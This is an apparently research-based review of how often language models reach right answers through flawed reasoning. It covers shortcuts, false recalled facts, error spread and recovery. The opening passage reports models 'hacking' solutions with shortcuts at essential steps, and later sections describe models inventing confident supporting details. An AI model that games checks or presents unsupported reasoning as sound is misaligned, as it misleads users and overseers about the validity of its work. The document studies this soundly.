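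The judging panel's errors add uncertainty too. On solutions that experts had labelled, the panel missed 39% of the hacked ones and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones. Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because the panel flagged fewer solutions than the experts did. But for a model that seldom takes shortcuts, false alarms could outnumber misses. With those error rates, a model that hacked 10% of its solutions would appear to hack about 21%. False alarms are probably rarer in ordinary use, because the expert-labelled sample included extra suspicious solutions, but the reported rates are still least certain to be lower bounds for the models with the lowest rates.

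Ren and colleagues found better evidence that shortcuts produce a real part of the score when they told three models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to decline problems. Under the strictest instructions, the share of right answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both right and free of shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost right answers had probably depended on shortcuts.

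### Proofs by newer models

In 2026, experts also graded research-level proofs, mostly giving a single verdict on the whole proof. In the First Proof project, mathematicians set problems from their own research and grade the answers. The best system in the second batch came from ETH Zurich and used several chatbots to check and improve ChatGPT's answers. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that it got six or seven of the ten problems "basically right", while Nature reported six. In *GTBench* (2026), a set of graph-theory problems, experts accepted 81% of GPT-5's proofs on one group of problems, while every other model tested produced a correct proof less than a third of the time.

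These results cannot give a process-error rate, because a proof that is basically right may still contain false steps. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that one wrong claim in the middle of a proof may not be visible on a surface reading. Mathematicians who checked First Proof answers had this difficulty. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that some answers had a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation, and others overstated a published result.

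Experts often haven't checked the proofs in larger collections. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), three GPT models proposed proofs or counterexamples for 125 of 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers. A new instance of the same model reviewed each attempt, so it could miss the same errors as the solver. The paper warns against reading the pass rates as rates of solved problems.

Counts of faulty steps exist for recent models in a neighbouring field. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (November 2026) asked models to prove that two programs behave the same way, in a format that software can check. Luna applied a proof rule wrongly in 77 tasks, while for Sol and Opus no single kind of invalid derivation appeared in more than seven tasks. In the 146 tasks where both Sol and Luna produced accepted proofs, 93 of Sol's proofs used no unproved assumptions,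 compared with two of Luna's. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no comparable step-by-step count by human experts for mathematical proofs by the newest models.

### Why the rates do not form a trend

The main results come from six quite different measurements:

| Study | Models | Problems | Judges | What counts | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 12 open-weight models | school to olympiad mathematics | at least three experts per solution | any error | 3.5% to 51.8% |
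| Guo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B | contest mathematics | graduate students | any error or gap | 50.4% |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro; o3 | contest mathematics | former olympiad competitors | invalid proof | about 8%; about 30% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | hard physics | physicists and two models, then the lead author | any false statement; load-bearing error | 15.6%; 1.3% |
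| Deng | small models | AIME problems that some of them never solved | two models | load-bearing error | 96.7% |
| Ren and colleagues | 11 models | contest and frontier science | three models | shortcut at an essential step | 8.2% to 44.1% |

The error rates in Omni-MATH (52%, in 2024), GSM8K (3.5%) and the Durham study (16%, in 2026) don't measure progress, because the problems, models and rules all differed between studies. Errors would appear to fall by 2026 if the comparison started with Omni-MATH, but to rise if it started with GSM8K.

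Comparisons within a study are more informative, since most of its design stays fixed. Zheng and colleagues' results isolate the effect of the problems fairly well, and show that difficulty alone can change the rate by tens of percentage points. Other properties of a problem also matter. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 16% of all solutions to PHYBench, a very hard set of physics problems, but in 42% of solutions to the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They suggest that a whole number is easier to guess and check than a formula.

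A model's strength only partly predicts how often its right answers come with flawed reasoning. Among the eleven models that Ren and colleagues tested, weaker ones tended to use more shortcuts to reach their right answers. But o3 had a far larger gap between its scores on answers and on proofs than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about the same on final answers. Some of that difference may come from how fully each model writes out its argument, since a terse solution can fail as a proof even if the model found a valid route to the answer.

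The effects of rigour and of the judge are harder to separate, because most research groups changed both at once. Guo et al. and Dekoninck et al. both had people grade contest solutions from 2025 reasoning models, but one group rejected any gap and the other allowed minor ones. They also used different models and problems, so the difference between 50% and 8% doesn't isolate the effect of the stricter rule. Having the same people grade one set of solutions under both rules would measure that effect.

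Showing a real trend would require testing older and newer models on the same problems, under the same rule and with the same judge. Ren and colleagues came close to this when they compared 2,577 solutions from successive versions of three model families, using one fixed judge from outside each family. Shortcuts became steadily less common from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but still appeared in 13% to 37% of all solutions in these two families. They also became less common from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, but version 4.8 took more shortcuts than 4.7 and got fewer answers right.

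## False statements of fact inside reasoning

Outside mathematics, many steps in a model's reasoning state facts recalled from memory. A reader has to check these against an outside source, but can check most steps of a proof against the question and the earlier steps. Researchers have found false statements of fact in a large share of traces with right answers, although most of the figures are for small models and rely on automatic judges.

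### Recalled and derived steps

In the apple problem, a reader can confirm that 23 − 20 is 3 from the numbers on the page. A trace about history might include a fact the model recalls from training, such as "the Sydney Opera House opened in 1973". Nothing earlier in the trace implies the date, so rereading the trace cannot confirm it. More careful logic doesn't help either, because if a recalled date is wrong, the conclusions drawn from it can be consistent with each other and still be unsupported.

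Suppose a question asks in which country the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born. This is a two-hop question, meaning that the model has to find one fact and use it to look up another. An invented trace might run:

> The architect of the Sydney Opera House was Arne Jacobsen.
> Arne Jacobsen was born in Copenhagen, which is in Denmark.
> So the answer is Denmark.

The answer is right, but the architect was Jørn Utzon. The second line is true and the conclusion follows from the lines above it, so the only error is the false fact in the first line. The conclusion depends on that false fact, and it is still right only because Utzon was also born in Copenhagen. If the question had asked for the architect's year of birth, the same error would have led to 1902 instead of 1918.

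One false fact can also cause a wrong answer. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares a smaller and a larger Qwen model on the same medical exam question. Their explanations were both fluent, confident and about the same length, but differed on one anatomical fact.

A model may state a fact incorrectly in its reasoning but correctly when asked about it separately. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, tested two small Qwen3 models on 2,500 questions. When a model gave a wrong answer, a larger model found the faulty step and, if the error was factual, turned that fact into a separate question. In nearly 70% of the cases with a faulty step, the small model answered the separate question correctly. The text before the error had probably caused it, although one correct answer does not prove that the model could recall the fact reliably. The questions came from a dataset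 that the paper also uses for mathematical training, so many of these facts were probably mathematical.

### The study of 10,734 traces

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, January 2026) reported that 50% to 69% of right answers from three small models came with flawed reasoning. The models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and can run on consumer hardware. The results are not estimates for the leading models of 2026.

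Advani collected 10,734 traces on school science questions (ARC), grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and questions that combine facts from Wikipedia (HotpotQA). About a quarter of the traces came from ordinary prompting, and the rest from tests of three ways to improve the reasoning. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning was highest on HotpotQA:

| Questions | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Average of the models |
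|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% | 67.9% |
| GSM8K | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% | 55.4% |
| ARC | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% | 51.4% |
| Average of the sets | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% | 58.2% |

Advani used language models to score each reasoning step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong, and counted a trace as flawed if its steps averaged below 0.8. A trace with one wrong step in four scores 0.75 and counts as flawed, but a trace with two wrong steps in ten scores exactly 0.8 and does not. A process-error rate would count both traces, so with the same marks it would be at least as high as Advani's rate. Advani tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 to balance missed flaws against false alarms, but published rates only for 0.8. At 0.7, the trace with one wrong step in four would have passed.

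The judges probably matter more than the threshold. In 2024, experts working for Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of GSM8K solutions with correct answers, while Advani's average for GSM8K is 55.4%. Both studies used Qwen and Llama models, and although the exact models and samples differed, such a large gap suggests that the automatic judges marked down many steps that experts would have accepted.

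The paper is also inconsistent about how the judging worked. The main text names three judge models and reports fairly good agreement on 500 steps, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.657, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The supplement names two other judge models, which had to answer yes or no to whether the supplied context fully supports the step. A judge that applied this test strictly would reject true facts missing from the context. Good agreement would not rule this out, since all the judges could reject the same true facts.

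The 67.9% for HotpotQA also includes errors other than false facts. When Advani sorted 1,000 flawed steps by type, about 25% of those from ordinary prompting contained invented information. Another 60% fell into a category that covers both wrong arithmetic and misapplied facts.

### False facts in the traces of newer models

In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) counted false statements in traces that reached the right answer. They took 200 such traces from each of six open-weight models during reinforcement learning and had GPT-4.1-mini label every sentence. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, 5,008 of 14,265 sentences (35%) contained a false statement. The rate ranged from 27% to 42% for the five reasoning models and was 46% for OLMoE, a non-reasoning model. On QuALITY, where the models had to answer questions about stories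 and articles from memory, the rate ranged from 44% to 55%.

A TriviaQA trace averaged about 12 sentences, so unless the false sentences were concentrated in a few traces, most traces with right answers contained at least one. The rate is probably lower in ordinary use, because the sample left out questions that a model had answered correctly on every attempt. One of the researchers checked by hand 200 facts labeled false and agreed with 98% of the labels, but those facts had already gone through a web search, so the sentence labels may be less accurate.

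The count also includes statements that the model later retracted. In the paper's example, a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona and is 3,000 metres tall, then drops both claims and correctly answers "Mount Everest". A reader who only wants to check the answer can ignore these claims. But when training rewarded such traces for their correct answers, the models became more likely to choose the false facts in later multiple-choice tests, and the increase was about the same whether or not the facts had been retracted.

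*Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning* (Maharana, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis. According to the review *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), one model got 95% of the diagnoses right, but specialists found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its traces. If both percentages cover the same cases, at least 63 of every 95 right diagnoses, or about two thirds, came with a clinical error, because only 5 in 100 diagnoses were wrong. These errors could include bad inferences as well as false facts.

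*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports factual errors separately from other errors. Physicians found factual errors in 37.5% of cases for the paper's own system, and more often for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The sample had only 12 pairs of traces, and for the paper's system the physicians read summaries of the reasoning.

Filtering can bring the rate of false statements close to zero. For *SafeMed-R1* (2026), clinicians reviewed 362,130 medical questions with written reasoning and kept 311,088 of them. Of the kept items with complete scores, 0.44% received the lowest mark for medical accuracy. This figure describes filtered training data, so it doesn't estimate how often a model makes mistakes in use.

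For legal reasoning, *LEGO* (2026) sorts about 430 errors by the earliest step that made the right answer unreachable. Using the earliest step matters because a wrong provision near the start can later look like a conflict between two provisions. In 33 cases the model had merged distinct legal concepts, and in 16 it had misread a legal effect. These counts include only failures, so they don't measure how often a right legal answer depends on a misstated law. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) could show this, because its annotators mark errors in the intermediate steps separately from errors in the conclusion. But it calls every intermediate step a premise, whether the model recalled it or derived it.

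All these counts also depend on what a checker does when it finds no evidence. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that searches the web for each factual step and flags the step as an error if the sources conflict or it finds none. Users can review the flags. Counting missing evidence as an error catches more false statements, but it also flags true ones that are hard to look up.

### Whether longer reasoning reduces false facts

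There is good evidence that some reasoning helps models recall facts. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on mostly simple questions, such as who wrote a certain book, and all three gave more right answers with reasoning on than off. Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, the model got 26.2% of SimpleQA-Verified questions right, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. In the 2022 experiment by Wei and colleagues, a row of dots gave no such benefit, but those models had not been trained to reason.

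Recalling related facts helped too. Gemini named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but got the right one when it reasoned and listed the kings in order. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the researchers gave it the facts from its own trace, except any that gave away the answer.

Recalling facts during reasoning works well only if the facts are true. Gekhman and colleagues checked each fact in the traces with a web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces with only true facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about people, books and products, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Much of this gap probably arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. When the researchers compared traces for the same question, choosing only those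 with true facts, rather than all traces that stated facts, raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 58.4% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied the length of reasoning in 14 reasoning models that had no access to outside sources. Longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most of them. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's share of false answers rose by more than 15 percentage points when its reasoning increased from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. The share for gpt-oss-20b rose by 25 points, and 95% of its new false answers were to questions it had declined to answer with shorter reasoning.

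Two of the models, Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, gave fewer false answers when they reasoned longer, mainly because they declined to answer more often. On SimpleQA, 93.1% of the false answers that Grok-3 mini avoided by reasoning longer became refusals. Longer reasoning mostly changed the models' willingness to answer and had little effect on what they could recall.

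gpt-oss-20b was asked when a researcher received an honour. In one trace, it began with "maybe in 2005", added invented supporting details and ended fairly confident in 2005, which was wrong. At low effort it had declined to answer the same question. Zhao and colleagues found that wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through a trace at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. Some of that shift is due to length alone, since a guess after 100 tokens is a smaller fraction of the way through a longer trace. But wrong answers also recurred more often at high effort, frequently with new invented details. A model can also alter a fact to fit an answer it has already reached.

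Whether more reasoning can help depends on whether the model has the fact at all. Zhao and colleagues show that reasoning without outside sources cannot add information about the answer beyond what the trained model already contains. If a question has *m* equally likely answers and the model contains *I* units of information about the right one, its accuracy can be at most

> (*I* + log 2) ÷ log *m*

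For a birthday that never appeared in training, *I* is 0 and *m* is 365, so the formula limits accuracy to about 12%, however long the model reasons. Guessing would do far worse. If the model does contain the fact, as in many of the cases Hu and colleagues found, more computation or a separate check might still recover it.

The two sets of experiments are therefore consistent. Zhao and colleagues also note that reasoning can still beat no reasoning, even though the gain from extra length levels off. In the filler-text test by Gekhman and colleagues, the benefit on SimpleQA-Verified peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined. Neither group counted the false statements in traces of each length, so a longer trace could contain more of them even if the answer stayed the same.

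Asking the small models Advani tested to critique or verify their steps lowered their reasoning score in 78% of conditions. Larger models may do better.

Researchers disagree about how training a model to reason, as opposed to letting it reason for longer, affects its factual accuracy. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek-R1 improved on SimpleQA while OpenAI's o3 made more false statements, and concludes that a full sequence of supervised training and reinforcement learning generally reduces false statements. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports growing evidence that reasoning models make more of them. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources on the question and found no comparison under matched conditions in which a specific change both improved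 reasoning and made the model less reliable on facts.

### Retrieval of documents

A model can use facts it never learned if a search tool retrieves documents and adds them to its input. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts. With a search tool, longer reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the share of false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, accuracy did not change when the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and the share of false answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

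Advani found that supplying the relevant text raised the average score for reasoning steps on HotpotQA by 0.51 to 0.93 standard deviations, depending on the model. The gain was 0.23 to 0.43 on GSM8K and close to zero on ARC. These results are a best case, because the models received text already known to be relevant, while a real search may return the wrong document. The paper does not report the share of right answers with flawed reasoning after retrieval, so it is unclear whether or how far that share fell from 67.9%.

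Invented information made up 29.7% of the flawed steps with retrieval, up from 25.2% without it. These are shares, so the number of steps with invented information would still have fallen if retrieval cut the total number of flawed steps by more than about 15%.

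## What happens after an error: spread, repair and errors that do not matter

A simple calculation suggests that long chains of reasoning should almost always fail. Suppose each step has a probability p of being wrong, and one wrong step anywhere ruins the answer. A chain of n steps then succeeds with probability

> (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step has a 1% chance of error, a 100-step chain succeeds 37% of the time. A chain of 456 steps, the average Lee and colleagues counted in QwQ-32B's AIME traces, succeeds about 1% of the time. QwQ-32B does far better than that on contest problems, so either its steps are much more than 99% reliable or the calculation is incomplete.

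In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use assumptions like those in a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun to calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of finishing without a mistake falls to 50%. If the model gets each step right with probability q, the number is ln 0.5 ÷ ln q, which is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that p stays the same along the chain, that the model never repairs a mistake, and that the answer depends on every step. All four assumptions can be false. Long chains do worse than the formula predicts if one error makes others more likely, and better if the model repairs mistakes or some steps aren't needed.

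### Whether one error leads to more

Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs almost no skill to test whether p stays constant. They gave the model a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached. In each turn of a conversation, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The model got credit for adding correctly even if the total was already wrong, so each turn's accuracy reflected only new mistakes.

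Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more new mistakes the models made, so the errors were not independent. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models learn in training to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with more.

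Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. However, the software had removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Within a single trace, a mistake stays in the input. The paper *FoE* (2026) links each error in a trace to the nearest earlier error that caused it. Fixing the original error prevented many later ones, but fixing a later error usually did not stop new ones while the original remained in the text.

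The chance of an error at each step can also rise steeply as a task gets longer. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), models did repetitive tasks almost perfectly up to a certain length, then failed almost completely. If the chance of an error at each step had been constant, accuracy would have declined much more gradually.

Even so, p can be very small. Sinha and colleagues also tested how many numbers a model could add within one turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If GPT-5 added the numbers one by one and never repaired a mistake, its error rate was about 0.01% per step. At an error rate of 1%, its accuracy would have fallen below 80% after 22 steps. GPT-5 may have needed fewer than 2,176 steps, because a long sum can in principle be split into parts.

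### Wrong steps that the answer never uses

Lee and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on how many errors matter. They turned 1,260 traces by five models into graphs that show which earlier steps each step uses, and had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each step of reasoning was correct. They then followed the wrong steps in the AIME traces and in traces on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The three reasoning models had written 684 of these traces:

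| Model | Problems | Wrong steps | Not connected to the final answer | Fed a right answer | Fed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME | 123 | 79.7% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME | 215 | 89.3% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | AIME | 61 | 63.9% | 3.3% | 32.8% |
| QwQ-32B | GPQA | 3,398 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA | 2,928 | 86.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPQA | 1,409 | 75.2% | 7.7% | 17.1% |

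On average, 79.6% of wrong steps were never connected to the final answer, 6.0% were connected to a right answer and 14.4% to a wrong one. These averages weight every row equally, although the AIME rows contain few errors. Pooling all 8,134 errors gives 82.8%, 6.0% and 11.2%. The paper also reports that 32.8% of the errors connected to an answer led to a right one. That figure is the average of the ratios for the six rows, while calculating it from the average shares of 6.0% and 14.4% would give 29%.

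Errors were less often harmless in models without reasoning training. For Qwen2.5-32B, 62.7% of wrong steps on AIME contributed to a wrong answer. For DeepSeek-V3, the share was 59.5% on GPQA but only 10.0% on AIME.

The researchers read 30 of the unconnected errors to see why the answer did not depend on them. In 12 cases the model had switched to another strategy, in 10 it had corrected the step soon afterwards, and in three it had rejected the assumption behind the step. Two errors were irrelevant facts. In the other three, the graph was missing a link that should have been there.

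Models checked work they had just written about 19 times per trace and checked a complete answer about six times. When a model explicitly replaced an earlier step, the judge rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements as correct. Corrections helped on balance, although most of the replaced steps were already right. The replacements were also more likely to contribute to a right final answer (20%, compared with 5% for the originals).

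All of these figures depend on language models as judges. When the researchers checked 153 steps that the judge had marked wrong, 94 were clearly wrong, 29 were partly wrong and 30 were not wrong. These false alarms probably make errors look more harmless than they are, since a correct step is unlikely to cause a wrong answer. The researchers also had GPT-5.1 redo the graphs of DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces. The share of errors that were unconnected barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%, but the share that fed a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The finding that most errors go unused is therefore much more reliable than any figure for how many contribute to a wrong answer.

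The graphs also show only what the written argument uses. Lee and colleagues measured how strongly steps influenced each other inside two of the models, and these measurements predicted the graphs' links little better than a rule that linked each step to the steps just before it. An error that the model abandons in its text could still have affected what it wrote next.

If only 14.4% of errors are fatal, a 1% error rate leaves a 0.144% chance of a fatal error per step, and the 100-step chain succeeds 87% of the time instead of 37%. It would succeed 72% of the time with the 32.8% from gpt-oss-120b's AIME traces, and about 99% with GPT-5.1's 1.1%. These results show how much the assumptions matter, but they don't estimate any model's reliability, because the 1% is invented and the calculation treats fatal errors as independent when in reality they cluster. QwQ-32B's 198 GPQA traces contained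 382 errors that contributed to a wrong answer, so the affected traces averaged at least 1.9 each, and probably more.

The original formula clearly fails on QwQ-32B's AIME traces. The judge found 123 wrong steps in 30 traces, or about 0.9% of all steps, so p was close to the hypothetical 1%. If every error led to a wrong answer and errors fell at random, fewer than 2% of traces would succeed. But only 13 of the errors contributed to a wrong answer, so at least 17 of the 30 traces had no such error.

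Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make a similar objection to a version of the formula that counts tokens instead of steps. They argue that whether a long answer is right depends on a few decision points, and that most tokens between them have little effect. The number of decision points may grow much more slowly than the text, or stop growing, in which case a longer answer need not be less reliable.

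### Errors that researchers insert

Hard problems produce both more errors and more wrong answers, so naturally occurring errors cannot show how much an error by itself harms the answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting errors into traces, as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) and *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) did to study faithfulness.

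Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginning of a correct GSM8K solution and asked them to finish it. They then repeated the test with one of five changes to the beginning, using 100 problems for each kind of change:

| Change | Example | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | 42 + 14 = 54 | 18.0 points |
| Different unit | 240 minutes becomes 14,400 seconds | 8.6 points |
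| False claim credited to the problem's author | the author thinks 40 + 5 = 4 | 2.8 points |
| Missing steps | the solution jumps to "the answer is" | 2.2 points |
| Irrelevant additions | years of birth in a problem about ages | 0.4 points |

In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and gives away half of the total. GPT-4o mini received an altered solution that put the total at 54 instead of 56. It halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another problem, Gemini 3 Flash received a solution with the line 40 − 7 = 89. It recalculated the result as 33, flagged the "typo" and got the right answer. Mistral Large also recalculated the result, but without identifying which number was wrong.

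Arithmetic errors reduced accuracy much more in small models than in large ones, a difference the average does not show. Accuracy fell from 80% to 22% for Ministral 3B and from 95% to 39% for Gemma 3 4B, but only from 99% to 92% for GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy. With 100 problems per test, a difference of a few points for a single model may be due to chance.

The loss from changed units is harder to interpret, because a converted quantity is still correct and many of the questions do not specify a unit. False claims sometimes caused wrong answers indirectly. Given the claim that 40 + 5 = 4, Ministral 8B reinterpreted the whole problem and answered 60 instead of 45, without using the false sum.

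GSM8K problems are easy for most current models, and a model that can solve a problem without the written steps can easily reach the right answer despite a wrong one. Jia and Mu (2026) therefore compared easy and hard tasks in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took traces that had reached the right answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. For Gemma 2 9B, the change led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks).

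This comparison varies both difficulty and the type of change, because only the GSM8K traces had altered numbers, while the others had false claims in words. When Jia and Mu put false claims into GSM8K traces, 6.5% of continuations went wrong. When they altered numbers in hard multi-step arithmetic, 64.5% did, and changing how far off the altered number was made a difference of no more than four percentage points. Difficulty therefore mattered far more than the type of error. The 40.9% is probably too high, because human annotators who checked a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard found that the error had spread in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. Their 24% was still higher than the 15% they found for MMLU.

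Most recoveries on GSM8K left a false line and a right answer in the text, with no visible correction. The judge classified 94.5% of continuations as ignoring the error and only 1.6% as correcting it. This split depends heavily on the judge's instructions, but when human annotators disagreed with the judge, it was usually because they found no correction where the judge had marked one.

### Recovery in reasoning models

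Training a model to reason seems to make recovery much more common. In Jia and Mu's tests, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed the error to a wrong answer in only 2.7% to 16.8% of continuations, depending on the task. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports a larger experiment on nine open-weight reasoning models.

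The researchers chose 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems that all the models had solved. They interrupted each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, applied one of seven interventions, and sampled eight continuations. Two of the interventions inserted an error, either a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. Four others inserted random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, the start of an unrelated trace, or a correct step by another model. The last paraphrased the trace so far. A model passed if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

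Most models passed almost every time. They did somewhat worse after early interventions, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. One problem asks for a two-digit number such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times the original number. The researchers inserted the false claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with the 5 in front. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the condition in the problem.

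Expressions of doubt like this one seem to help. They appeared in about 15% of sentences in undisturbed traces, became much more common right after an intervention and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing kept the content the same but removed more than half of these expressions, and it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other intervention. But when the researchers added "Wait" after an inserted wrong step in the logic problems, the pass rate rose by less than one percentage point. It had little room to rise, so this test cannot show whether doubt causes recovery from errors. Adding "Wait" after the start of an unrelated trace raised the pass rate by 7 to 21 points.

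The model that continues a trace matters more than the model that started it. QwQ-32B passed 97.1% of the time when it took over traces from the smallest model, while the smallest model passed 67.1% of the time when it took over from QwQ-32B. Recovery also takes extra text. A wrong step made traces 9% to 32% longer for eight of the models, and almost five times as long for Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

These pass rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, since every model had already solved every problem. Some of the supposed errors may also have been harmless. In the paper's example of a wrong step for the two-digit problem, placing a 5 in front gives 500 plus the original number, which is 12 less than nine times the original. This matches the problem statement, so the model had no error to recover from.

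### Early and late mistakes

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, found that models recover much less well from errors at the start of a trace. They sampled 64 traces for each of 60 AIME problems from two small reasoning models. They counted everything before the word "Alternatively" as the first step, so a first step could contain a whole attempt at the problem. They judged the step by making the model answer immediately after it and checking whether that answer was right.

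When the first step was wrong, accuracy on the final answer was about 40% lower. Problem difficulty explains only part of this, because the gap was still 33% among the easiest problems and 43% among the hardest. To test cause and effect, the researchers took a correct solution, removed the sentences that revealed the answer, changed any remaining mention of it by 1 or 10, and inserted the resulting text as the first step. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got 94.8% of the answers right with the unchanged text but only 28.5% with the altered text. Qwen3-8B fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

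The altered text was an almost complete solution with a wrong result, which is much harder to reject than a single bad line. Von Recum and colleagues found near-perfect recovery. This feature of the altered text and their choice of problems that every model could solve probably explain most of the difference. On a separate benchmark of flawed first steps, Liao and colleagues found a loss of at most 11.4% among eight models.

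Late errors can do more damage than early ones. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), changing a number in the second of four steps in a GSM8K solution cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by about 15%, while changing one in the last step cut it by about 52%. Jia and Mu found the opposite pattern. In their tests, 33.5% of errors spread when they came a quarter of the way through a trace, and 22.5% did when they came three quarters of the way through. Both results make sense if an early error has more steps to spread through, but an error in the last step leaves no room for repair. Jia and Mu made no changes that late.

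The timing of a model's corrections is also related to whether its answer is right. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied 6,000 AIME traces by Qwen3-8B and found that a single early correction was often compatible with sound reasoning. Traces with wrong answers more often had serious backtracking that continued and clustered near the end. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports that early errors typically carry through to the end of a trace, but its error analysis covers 601 traces with wrong answers, so it leaves out those in which the model repaired its mistake.

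### Correct steps with a wrong answer

A trace can also fail without a single wrong step. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, gave models logic problems with operators that combine two true-or-false values. Some of the operators had invented names, and each problem included a table that defined its operator. ZENT, for example, gives True if exactly one of the two values is True. A short invented trace with the kind of failure they found would run:

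> True ZENT False is True.
> True ZENT True is False.
> False ZENT True is True.
> The answer is False.

All three steps are correct, but the stated answer contradicts the last one. Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors on 450 problems that required seven such steps, and all 31 were of this kind. In every case the right answer was True and the model answered False. Rao and colleagues ran a second set of 300 problems and used a program to check the steps. The model made 34 errors, and in each case its steps correctly reached True before it answered False.

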